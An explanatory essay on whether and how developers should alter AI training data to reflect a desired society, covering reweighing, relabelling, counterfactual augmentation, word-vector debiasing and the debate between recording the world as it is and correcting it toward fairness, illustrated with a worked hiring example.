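# The ethics of altering datasets to show a desired society, and who decides what counts as correct data

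## What it means to alter a dataset toward a desired picture of society

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from training data, which is the text, images or records that their developers gather. Developers can change this data before training. Most changes are routine, such as deleting duplicates, but some are meant to make the data show society as someone thinks it should be. People disagree about whether developers should make such changes and who may decide what the changed data should show.

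Suppose a firm wants a model that scores job applicants, and it has records of 100 past applicants, 50 men and 50 women. It hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. A model trained on these records will tend to score men higher. The firm could use the records as they are, or it could change them to show equal hiring rates for men and women, which never happened at this firm.

### How a model picks up the pattern

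Training consists of many small corrections. The model predicts the outcome for a record, and the training program compares the prediction with the recorded answer (the "ground truth") and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly closer. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for hiring somebody from bad ones. If an applicant's sex helps to predict who got the job, a model that uses it makes fewer errors. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) found this effect in language models. The gap between a model's scores for paired sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" grew during training as the model's error fell.

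Deleting the column that records sex often does little to reduce discrimination, because other columns (occupation, working hours, marital status) carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested this with decision trees, simple models that sort records through a series of questions. They measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. For the firm, that is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points. On a census dataset about income, the gap in the model's predictions was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data about occupations, deleting the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

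### Ways of changing the data

Curation is any choice about which data to include, leave out, relabel or weight. Altering a dataset to show a desired society is curation with that aim, and it uses the same methods as other curation.

Removing items is the bluntest of these tools and can change a dataset's picture of society by accident. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI deleted violent and sexual pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased. A test model trained on the filtered pictures produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI then gave extra weight to the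 kinds of picture that the filters had removed too often, which brought both words to within about 1% of their earlier frequency. This was curation but not alteration toward an ideal, because OpenAI was trying to match the unfiltered collection, in which most chief executives were already men. For the next model, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes looser filters, which reduced the bias against generating women.

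Adding items usually means collecting more of whatever is scarce, which is slow when the items are pictures of people. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recommends informed consent from everyone depicted, an easy way to withdraw it, and a written statement of purpose before collection begins.

Reweighing leaves every record in place and changes how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders compute the weight as follows:

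weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Each record's weight is the share of records with the same sex and hiring outcome that one would expect if sex and hiring had no connection, divided by their share in the actual data. Half of the firm's applicants are women and 40% of all applicants were hired, so without a connection hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 2. Hired men make up 30% instead of the expected 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.67.

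| Applicants | In the records | Weight | Count after reweighing | Count after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Women, not hired | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 30 |
| Men, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 | 20 |
| Men, not hired | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 30 |

Some learning programs cannot handle weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders copy some records and drop others until the groups reach the same sizes.

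Their relabelling method, which they call "massaging", reaches the same totals by changing the recorded hiring decisions. The number of changes needed in each direction is the gap times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total, which here is 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Ten women are changed from "not hired" to "hired", and ten men from "hired" to "not hired". A preliminary model ranks all the applicants, and the method picks the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest, since these were presumably the closest decisions. Twenty of the 100 records then no longer match what the firm did.

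Free text has no column for sex to use in reweighing. Lu and colleagues instead use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped and the correct answer unchanged. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" is paired with "the man cleaned the kitchen". The method does not swap words that refer to a named person, so Queen Elizabeth does not become a king. In a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, the method cut the measured link between gender and occupation by 66%, while the system's overall score hardly changed, going from 67.2 to 67.4.

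Swapping gendered words mechanically can produce absurd sentences. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) replaces the dictionary of word pairs with a model that writes the altered sentence, which handles grammar and words outside the dictionary better. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) still traces poor results to swapped text that ignores the social context of gender, and proposes filtering out the weakest examples.

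Developers can also generate data from scratch. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, points out that synthetic data frees them from some of the constraints of reality and therefore leaves more room for subjectivity. She compares the task to asking an artist to draw all of humankind, who may vary the skin tones but still put everyone in middle-class American surroundings. A related method is to rewrite existing text. In June 2025, as Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, xAI's founder Elon Musk announced that the company's chatbot would revise the record of human knowledge and that a later version would be retrained on the result. Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) quotes the plan as "adding missing information and deleting errors". Musk presented this as correction, but people who disagree with him about what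 counts as an error would say he was altering the data toward his ideal.

### Three complaints about data

Someone who calls the firm's records "biased" may be making any of three complaints about the same 40-point gap. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, from societal bias, where accurate data record objectionable social structures. It further divides statistical bias into faults of sampling and faults of measurement.

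The complaint may be sampling bias, meaning that the records do not match the population they represent. Perhaps the firm's full archive shows that it hired 40% of the men and 40% of the women, but the clerk who digitised 100 files happened to pick too few successful women and too many successful men. Reweighing then makes the hiring rates in the sample match those in the archive.

It may be measurement bias, where a recorded value differs systematically from what it is meant to measure. The firm wants qualified people, and "hired" is a stand-in for "qualified". Perhaps 20 men and 20 women were qualified, and the interviewers turned away ten of the women and hired ten unqualified men instead. In that case the relabelled records are closer to the truth than the originals, provided the ranking picked the right people. Weighting the records can have a similar effect. *Identifying and Correcting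 Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proves that training on biased labels with suitable weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a somewhat different mix of applicants.

Or it may be historical bias, an accurately recorded pattern that past injustice helped to produce. Perhaps 30 men and 10 women really were qualified, because the local college had for decades admitted few women to the relevant course. The sample and the measurement are both sound, so reweighing now produces statistics for a hypothetical town where the college had admitted more women all along.

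The table above is the same in all three stories. Kamiran and Calders apply their methods both to measurement errors and to accurate patterns. One of their examples is a hospital survey in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. In another, ethnicity helps a bank predict whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage payments. Although that pattern is accurate, they want it removed from the model because acting on it is unethical and illegal.

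The change is plainly an alteration toward an ideal only in the case of historical bias. In the other two stories, the firm is trying to recover a fact about its archive or its applicants' abilities. Real cases can also combine these stories. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, object to methods that remove the whole gap when other attributes, such as education, may explain part of it. If some of the 40 points reflect bad interviewing and the rest reflect the college, closing the whole gap both corrects an error and alters the data toward an ideal.

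The firm also can't tell from its records alone which diagnosis is right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that an unrepresentative sample can create a link between sex and outcome that looks very much like one produced by history. The firm needs evidence from elsewhere, which may be hard to get because it can see how people performed in the job only if it hired them.

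Misdiagnosing the source of a dataset's bias wastes effort at best. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. A colleague with a hiring model follows her example and collects more records of women, but sees no change because his labels are human ratings already biased against women. The firm would see no change either. Fifty more women judged by the same interviewers would add about 10 hirings and 40 rejections, leaving the rate at 20%.

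Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out mathematically when such repairs succeed. They assume that both groups truly contain the same share of positive cases and that only the disadvantaged group's data are corrupt. For the firm, this means taking the men's 60% as the true rate for women too. Their correction counts each hired woman six times, whether five out of six files of hired women went missing or the interviewers wrongly rejected two thirds of the qualified women. This gives 60 hirings for every 40 rejections. Kamiran and Calders arrive at a weight of 2 because they hold overall hiring at 40% and move both sexes toward it. The records can't show which target is right, so someone has to assume what the rate was or decide what it should have been.

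Reweighing can fail completely when two faults in the data combine. Suppose 20 of 80 women are qualified, and the men are qualified at the same rate of one quarter. Two thirds of the unqualified women's files are then lost, and interviewers mark half of the qualified women as unqualified. Of the 40 women's files that remain, ten are labeled qualified, which is again a quarter. Because the labels show no gap between women and men, reweighing changes nothing, although half of the qualified women are mislabeled. Blum and Stangl also concede that equal true rates may not be realistic in every setting. Where the true rates differ, the same formula no longer repairs the data but makes it reflect a view of how things ought to be.

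Some people make that statement openly. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes debiasing input data as, on one reading, an attempt to model the "world as it should be". Credit reporting offers a precedent from outside AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. The reports leave out something that happened because of a view about how long it should count against a person.

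### Changes to data, to later training and to output

A model's behaviour can be changed without altering its original training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that add to or filter the training data from methods that adjust a language model afterwards, through further training on instructions. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of such later training. The model receives pairs of sentences, one generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 under set rules and one that a human has edited to reduce gender bias, and training makes the edited kind more likely. These pairs are data of a sort, but training on them leaves the original text unchanged.

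Developers can also leave the model alone and change what the finished system does. The firm could keep its records and its model but set a lower passing score for women. OpenAI made this kind of change after DALL·E 2 was already in use. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique "applied at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" names no race or gender. In the company's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI said it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The standard could have been the population of firefighters instead, so choosing the world's population was a decision about what the pictures should show. Google made a similar decision about its image search. Suresh and Guttag report that women ran 5% of the 500 largest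 American companies in 2018, and that Google changed its results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women than before.

These differences matter in public disputes, such as the one in 2024 over Google Gemini's pictures of people. A company can quickly withdraw an instruction to a finished system without changing the underlying model, but it is harder to undo what a model has learned in training. OpenAI said it filtered DALL·E 2's training pictures so strictly because it could teach the model something new later, but making it forget would be much harder. An altered dataset also affects more than one product, since every model later trained on it learns from the altered picture of society.

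## The case for recording the world as it is

The firm could also leave its records unchanged. On this view, the dataset should show that the firm hired 30 men and 10 women, and anyone who objects to the pattern should change how the firm hires or how it uses the model.

Goldberg (2021), a computer scientist, applies this argument to language models, which learn to predict text. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* responds to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors describe the risks of training such models on huge amounts of web text. Goldberg agreed with most of the paper but objected that it took for granted one answer to a political question, that a good model reflects the world as the authors think it should be.

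Goldberg argues that a model of language should reflect language as people use it, including slurs, insults and phrases such as "woman doctors". People also disagree about how the world should be, so a model that shows a better world shows some group's version of it. He calls the version in the paper North American and left-leaning. He adds that a model trained without slurs cannot recognise them, so a moderation tool built on it would let very toxic messages through. He does not want every product to produce slurs, and he accepts that there could be two kinds of language model, one that is faithful to its text and one that is not, and that the choice between them would depend on the use.

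A commenter on Goldberg's page, romanwerpachowski, added that selecting text by hand can replace random error with the researcher's own bias. For example, a researcher who thinks Reddit is trash will include less of it than one who finds it diverse.

### Replies to Goldberg

Some readers answered that Goldberg had misread the paper. One pointed out that its warnings only describe what follows if a model produces abusive text that people then read. The day after publishing, Goldberg added a note accepting that the passage could be a list of risks for careful users to weigh. He wrote that his charge of one-sidedness no longer applies on that reading. The rest of his view does not depend on what Bender and her co-authors meant.

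The objection about sampling is more damaging. Bender argued on Twitter that web text does not represent a natural distribution of language use. Another commenter, MadamePratolungo, noted that many people have no internet access or don't spend their time posting on Reddit. She gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that linked Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims have nothing to do with it. Goldberg replied that he had meant the data and not the world, and that text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit. That is consistent, but it narrows his claim to one about a collection of text that somebody chose. The computational linguist Anna Rogers has answered that such curation is unavoidable.

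Models can also exaggerate patterns in their data. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier work in which models trained on gender-biased image collections showed more gender bias than the collections did. For example, suppose the firm's model uses only an applicant's sex and always predicts the likelier outcome. Because 60% of the men and 20% of the women were hired, it predicts "hired" for every man and "not hired" for every woman, which turns a 40-point gap in the records into a 100-point gap in the predictions. Goldberg conceded that language models probably over-represent common events and under-represent rare ones, and he called this a defect to fix. So even a developer who wants only a faithful model may have to intervene.

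### Honesty toward users

People who rely on a model usually want to know about the actual world. Suppose the firm trains a model on the reweighed records, and a manager uses it to find out how men and women fared in the past. The model will give a hiring rate of about 40% for each group, when the real rates were 60% for men and 20% for women. Governments that demand accurate output from AI appeal to the same concern.

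There is good evidence that models learn true facts about society from ordinary text. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined word vectors, which are lists of about 300 numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The vectors came from 840 billion words or word pieces of web text. For each of 50 occupations, the researchers computed how much closer its word lay to eight female words, such as "woman" and "she", than to eight male ones:

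association = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities

The correlation between how strongly an occupation's name was associated with women and the percentage of women in that occupation, according to American labour statistics for 2015, was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

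These figures show that the associations follow the real proportions closely, but not that they have the right strength. The correlation would still be 0.90 if every association were twice as strong, so a model could pass this test even if its associations exaggerate the real differences.

Accurate data about groups can also lead to unsupported claims about individuals. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". Caliskan and her co-authors found that Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Across the 50 occupations, it used "he" in most cases and "she" in about a quarter, and the word vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. The English translation adds a gender that the Turkish writer never specified. Because a faithful statistical record caused this error, an honest translation requires changing the output.

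Another worry is that altering data could change a culture without people noticing. Bryson (2016) discussed this in *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?*, a response to a proposal to remove gender associations from word vectors. She argued that because people learn language from examples, machines that use words in new ways might change how people talk and even how they think. That might do some good, but she asked whether technology companies should set the new norms and whether the law would regulate them. She preferred giving people measurements they could use to change their culture deliberately over what she called "injected subliminal cultural change".

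Developers can answer much of this objection by publishing what they changed and why, though this doesn't settle who chooses the changes. The honesty argument therefore supports disclosure more strongly than it supports leaving data alone. A company misleads users when it alters data without documenting the change, and also when it presents an unaltered scrape of the web as a picture of humanity.

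### Seeing injustice in order to measure it

The 40-point gap in the firm's records is evidence that something went wrong, at the firm or at the local college. Reweighing reduces the gap to zero, so anyone who has only the altered version can't discover the problem or tell whether it is getting better.

Caliskan and colleagues summarise this position as "awareness is better than blindness". In their word vectors, European-American names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did. They worked out that if a simple program rated film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is, it would score a sentence higher with a European-American actor's name in it than with an African-American actor's name. Because the vectors were unaltered, they could see that fault before anybody built the program.

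They also found that the vectors associated mental illness with more negative words than physical illness, as people do in psychological tests. They asked whether this is a prejudice and who decides whether to correct it. Ideas about prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. A developer who removes the prejudices recognised today may miss others that people will recognise later, and may also remove the evidence they would need to recognise them.

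It is also difficult to measure how a small group fares, because a dataset may contain too few records of it. Romanwerpachowski gave the example of a German credit dataset, popular in fairness research, that has only 1,000 entries. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would on average contain fewer than one. This is a reason to prefer large collections to small, carefully chosen ones, although a curator could also deliberately collect more records of Sorbs.

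In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested Goldberg's point about recognising slurs by training language models on text from which they had filtered toxic documents. One filter removed about 9% of the Pile, a large public text collection. The resulting model's scores on four tests of identifying toxic text fell by about 1% on average, while its measured tendency to generate such text fell by about 18%. Goldberg was right about the direction of the effect, but the loss in detection was small compared with the drop in toxic output. The filter also left 91% of the text in place, no doubt with many slurs in it, so the experiment did not test his extreme case of a model trained on text without any slurs.

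Researchers can use the unaltered record for measurement without training every model on it. The firm can keep its 100 files in an archive for study and train its hiring model on a reweighted copy. Detection tools are a partial exception because they have to learn what abuse looks like.

### Using models to study societies

Historians and social scientists may want to study the patterns that a fairness engineer wants to remove. Goldberg reported hearing from historians and sociologists that they would like models trained on a body of text with all its biases intact. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of old job advertisements. A researcher who wants to infer whether men or women mostly did a certain job needs the same associations that would be harmful in a program for scoring applicants.

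Few people dispute that some uses call for data that records the world as it is. MadamePratolungo, one of Goldberg's sharpest critics, agreed that an anthropologist of Reddit would want a model of Reddit "bias and all". She objected only to using such special cases to justify a general-purpose text generator that misinforms its users.

Even for research, text is an imperfect record of society, because people tend not to mention what they take for granted. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, observe that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". A historian who counted phrases might conclude that most nurses were men. Word vectors avoid this mistake because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears, and they place "nurse" nearer to "female" than to "male". But they also strengthen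 patterns that are weaker in the raw counts, so a researcher's results reflect the method as well as the society.

The argument succeeds for the models that researchers need, but it does not settle what a bank or a search engine should use. Goldberg implicitly concedes this by allowing for two kinds of model.

### Fixing the application and not the data

Goldberg doubted that the language model was the right place to prevent unwanted behaviour. He thought the larger application might be better, and that developers should decide case by case. With the job advertisements, for example, the same association helps the historian but harms the applicant, so a single change to the shared training data will be wrong for one of them.

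Caliskan and colleagues describe AI as perception followed by action, so that altering the associations a system learns changes what it perceives and leaves it with an incomplete picture of the world. People can know a stereotype and still decide to treat someone fairly, and they suggest building a similar ability into AI systems, for example through explicit rules that keep learned prejudice out of the system's actions. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan recommends treating biases "as part of the language" and setting out explicitly what is acceptable. However, the 2016 draft also advises developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible.

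Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the view that biased word vectors merely reflect a biased society. They rejected it as a reason to do nothing, because software built on the vectors could amplify the bias. A search engine might rank John's page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name. The researchers granted that the original associations might be useful in special cases but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

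Their method changes the finished word vectors and leaves the training text alone. It first finds a "gender direction" from the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he". For each word that should be neutral, it then subtracts the part of the vector that lies along this direction:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · gender direction) × gender direction

The result is rescaled to its original length. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 leading "she is to he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of word meaning barely changed (the largest drop was from 54.5 to 54.1), so any loss of information was too small for those tests to detect. The tests did not cover facts such as the share of women among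 nurses.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender information remained. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words from the original vectors and had a program sort the altered versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original association for 88.88% of them, down from 98.25%, while guessing would give 50%. For a second method, which tried to confine gender to one part of each vector during training, the classifier's accuracy was 96.53%.

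This is because the methods changed each word's distance from words like "she" but left its distance from other words mostly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that reads CVs could use such words to learn to prefer men, without using an explicitly gendered word.

This finding is a problem for people who want to leave the data alone and repair the model later, since both repairs came after the choice of text and both were superficial. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, conclude that changes made before training are more stable. They trained small, cheap language models on about 100 million words. In one experiment they used counterfactual data augmentation, the gender-swapping method of Lu and colleagues, which enlarged the collection by about 59%. The resulting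 model had less measured bias than the one trained on the original text and nearly the same language performance. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the balancing itself.

The same experiments bear on the claim by Caliskan and her co-authors that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". Across 16 standard language models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between performance and bias, which fits the idea that models learn prejudice along with the rest of language. But the gender-balanced model was much less biased and performed almost as well, so better performance does not always come with more bias, at least on their tests of grammar and general knowledge.

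An application can behave well even if the association remains inside the model. If the firm sets a lower passing score for women, the model's remaining ability to guess who is a woman doesn't matter. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) groups methods for reducing toxic output from language models into further training, controlling word choice as the model writes, and shifting the model's internal activity.

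### Does unpleasant training data make a model easier to control?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, provide the most direct evidence for dealing with toxicity after the training data is chosen. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of five percentage points, up to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice and then tried several ways of reducing toxic output.

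The researchers hypothesised that a model trained on little toxic text never forms a distinct concept of toxicity. On this view, its internal pattern for toxicity overlaps with patterns for other things, so suppressing one damages the others. The main technique, steering, finds the internal patterns that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the model's activity away from the toxic side as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of test prompts. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

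| Training data | No later change | Instruction in the prompt | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | 41.40 | 32.12 | 36.30 | 19.82 | 38.86 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 29.07 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 27.45 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before any later changes, but less toxic after every later change in the table. Under steering, toxicity rose again once the share of 4chan text passed 10%. The added text helped only a little when the later change was training on example answers, another common method (37.62 with 4chan text, 39.27 without). In a separate test, prompts designed to break the model's restraints succeeded against the strongly steered models 38.5% of the time with 4chan text and 46% without it.

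Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan data. Its error rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering had almost no such effect. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. If a company released the raw files of the model trained with 4chan data, a user who skipped the steering would have the more toxic of the two models.

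The experiment only partly supports recording the world as it is. Li and colleagues designed their mixture of filtered web text and 10% 4chan, choosing the percentage that gave the best result, rather than recording the web as it is. Toxicity is also easier to isolate than historical bias. An abusive post is toxic by itself, whereas the unfair pattern in the firm's records appears only across all 100 files. Li and colleagues did not test whether training on more examples of an unfair pattern would make it easier to suppress, and they leave other kinds of unwanted data to future work.

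*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) weakens the case for routine filtering. The researchers compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better when trained on everything for long enough. This undercuts the claim that discarding text is necessary for quality. It does not show that unfiltered models treat people fairly, because the filters selected for traits such as English and low repetition, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The result also depends on enormous computing power. The researchers estimate that a collection of 240 trillion word pieces might need about 10^30 arithmetic operations before using all of it became the best choice.

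*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well improved a model's behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of them behaving badly. The paper connects this with the evidence that toxic text can help, but notes that developers may still need to filter especially harmful examples. The more successful method keeps the unpleasant text, as Goldberg would wish, but also adds invented documents that show how AI systems ought to behave.

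## The case for correcting data toward a fairer society

Suppose the firm trains its model on its unaltered records. The model scores the next 100 applicants, the firm again hires about 30 men and 10 women, and those decisions become training data for the next model. People who favour altering the data argue that training on records made under injustice perpetuates it in this way, so a developer who leaves the records unchanged is also taking a side.

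*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) describes how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, predicted A-level grades when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. Ofqual used an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to that school's earlier results. A strong student could therefore get a lower grade than she deserved because earlier students at her school had done poorly. The algorithm worked as designed, but it disproportionately harmed poorer students and Black, Asian and minority ethnic students.

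### Whose views web text over-represents

Language models learn mostly from web text. Goldberg defended this text as a record of how people write when he criticised *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In that paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that web text leaves people out at every stage of its production.

Internet users are younger than the world's population as a whole and more likely to live in developed countries. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Other surveys found that women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment also drives some people away. Research has documented Twitter users who received death threats and then had their own accounts suspended, while the senders kept theirs.

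The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, excludes every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This filter removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages written by and for LGBTQ people, including text that describes these groups positively or reclaims slurs.

Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the population. This is partly an inference, because most of their figures show who writes on the web rather than what those people believe, but the figures do show that web text is a poor sample of humanity.

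Some of the remedies would only correct sampling bias. If men write 67% of a collection, counting each woman's text about twice as much gives the sexes equal weight. Someone who wants data to record the world as it is could accept that. But the paper also objects to wording that a perfect sample would still contain, such as "women doctors", or "tantrum" for a woman's account of the sexism she experienced. Removing such wording would move the data toward an ideal.

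The authors defend that step by arguing that developers have no apolitical option. Men and women, for example, differ significantly in what they judge to be sexual harassment online, so any definition built into a filter will match some people's views and conflict with others'. This is also true of a definition that keeps the older norm, which a model may then help to entrench. The authors also describe a loop like the firm's, in which people publish a model's stereotyped text on the web and later models learn from it.

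### Labels that define what is normal

Image collections usually come with labels, and somebody has to choose the categories. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) argue that this gives the labeller power to decide what counts as a "legitimate, normal, or correct way of being".

Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that was central to progress in image recognition. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and these categories included many insults. The ImageNet team later judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people to be potentially offensive and planned to remove them. Another collection, Tencent ML-Images, still had categories such as "bad person" and "mamma's boy". A third, 80 Million Tiny Images, used racial slurs as labels, and its curators withdrew it after the press reported on a draft of the paper.

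The case for changing data is easier to make when a label never recorded a fact. A photograph cannot show that somebody is a bad person, so deleting a label that says so removes no factual information. The argument is weaker for a firm's hiring records, which correctly state whom it hired. The dispute there is whether a model that judges future applicants should treat "hired" as the right answer.

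### Fairness tests that accept the record

Developers often check a model with a fairness metric, a formula that compares the model's results for different groups. Wachter and colleagues point out that many of these metrics treat the recorded outcomes as correct. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces every recorded outcome always passes it, and "bias transforming" if such a model can fail it.

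A common bias-preserving metric, equalised odds, requires the model to be right and wrong at the same rates for each group, judged against the recorded outcomes. Suppose the firm tests a model on its 100 past applicants and gets these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, of those the firm hired | 27 of 30 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Selected, of those the firm rejected | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
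| Selected in total | 29 of 50 (58%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The model passes because its rates are the same for both sexes, at 90% and 10%, but it still selects men more than twice as often as women. It therefore fails demographic parity, a bias-transforming metric that requires equal selection rates.

Wachter and colleagues classified 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of these qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute, such as sex or race. A developer who picks one of the 20 without much thought will therefore probably accept the recorded data as the standard.

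These metrics test a model's output and do not change its training data, but changing the data can affect the results. If the firm first relabels its records so that 20 men and 20 women count as hired, a model that reproduces the new labels passes both tests. An auditor who saw only a perfect score on equalised odds could not tell whether the firm had trained the model on the original records or the relabelled ones.

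The authors openly state that their argument depends on the reader objecting to at least some existing inequality, and they grant that someone who doesn't could reject their conclusion. They support this premise with European Union law, which they read as aiming to change unequal conditions as well as to stop unequal treatment. They argue that a company that uses a bias-preserving metric where past discrimination is established may have to justify the resulting gap in court. They do not claim that the law already imposes a general duty to remove inequality in advance.

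They also warn against applying demographic parity blindly. If a bank approves loans for two groups at equal rates although one earns less because of past injustice, more people in that group may get loans they can't repay. The resulting bankruptcies would leave the group worse off. Altering lending records carries the same danger, since training a model to treat a likely default as a safe loan doesn't raise the borrower's income.

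### Algorithmic reparation

Equal rates may also be too modest a goal. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) criticise most work on fair machine learning for assuming that society already rewards merit and that developers need only remove distortions. They want AI systems to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived.

*Algorithmic Reparation* uses the example of a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon left out applicants' sex and trained the tool on ten years of its own employment data, which came mostly from men. The tool gave lower scores to applications that mentioned a women's college or women's organisations. Amazon tried to correct it, but the tool kept picking up other signs of gender, and the company eventually retired it. The paper proposes the opposite design, which uses each applicant's gender to raise the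 scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. The system might also lower scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity. If that proves unworkable, the authors would rather not use machine learning for hiring at all.

The difference from reweighing shows up in the firm's workforce. The firm has hired 30 men and 10 women, so if it makes its next 40 hires at equal rates, it will have 50 men and 30 women. To reach 40 of each, it would have to hire 10 men and 30 women from the next 50 men and 50 women who apply, which reverses the original rates. Supporters would call this repair, but opponents would answer that the men who now lose out are different people from the men who gained before.

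Most of these measures change a model's scores or the thresholds for decisions. The proposal for training data is to bring in archivists and museum curators, who have professional experience with consent, inclusion and deciding what not to collect. The authors expect a public backlash like the one against affirmative action, and they note that laws often forbid collecting or using the attributes their method needs. They propose a programme but do not test it, so how such a system would perform is unknown. Zhang (2023) observes in *Redress and worldmaking* that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means, so even the programme's goal is open to dispute.

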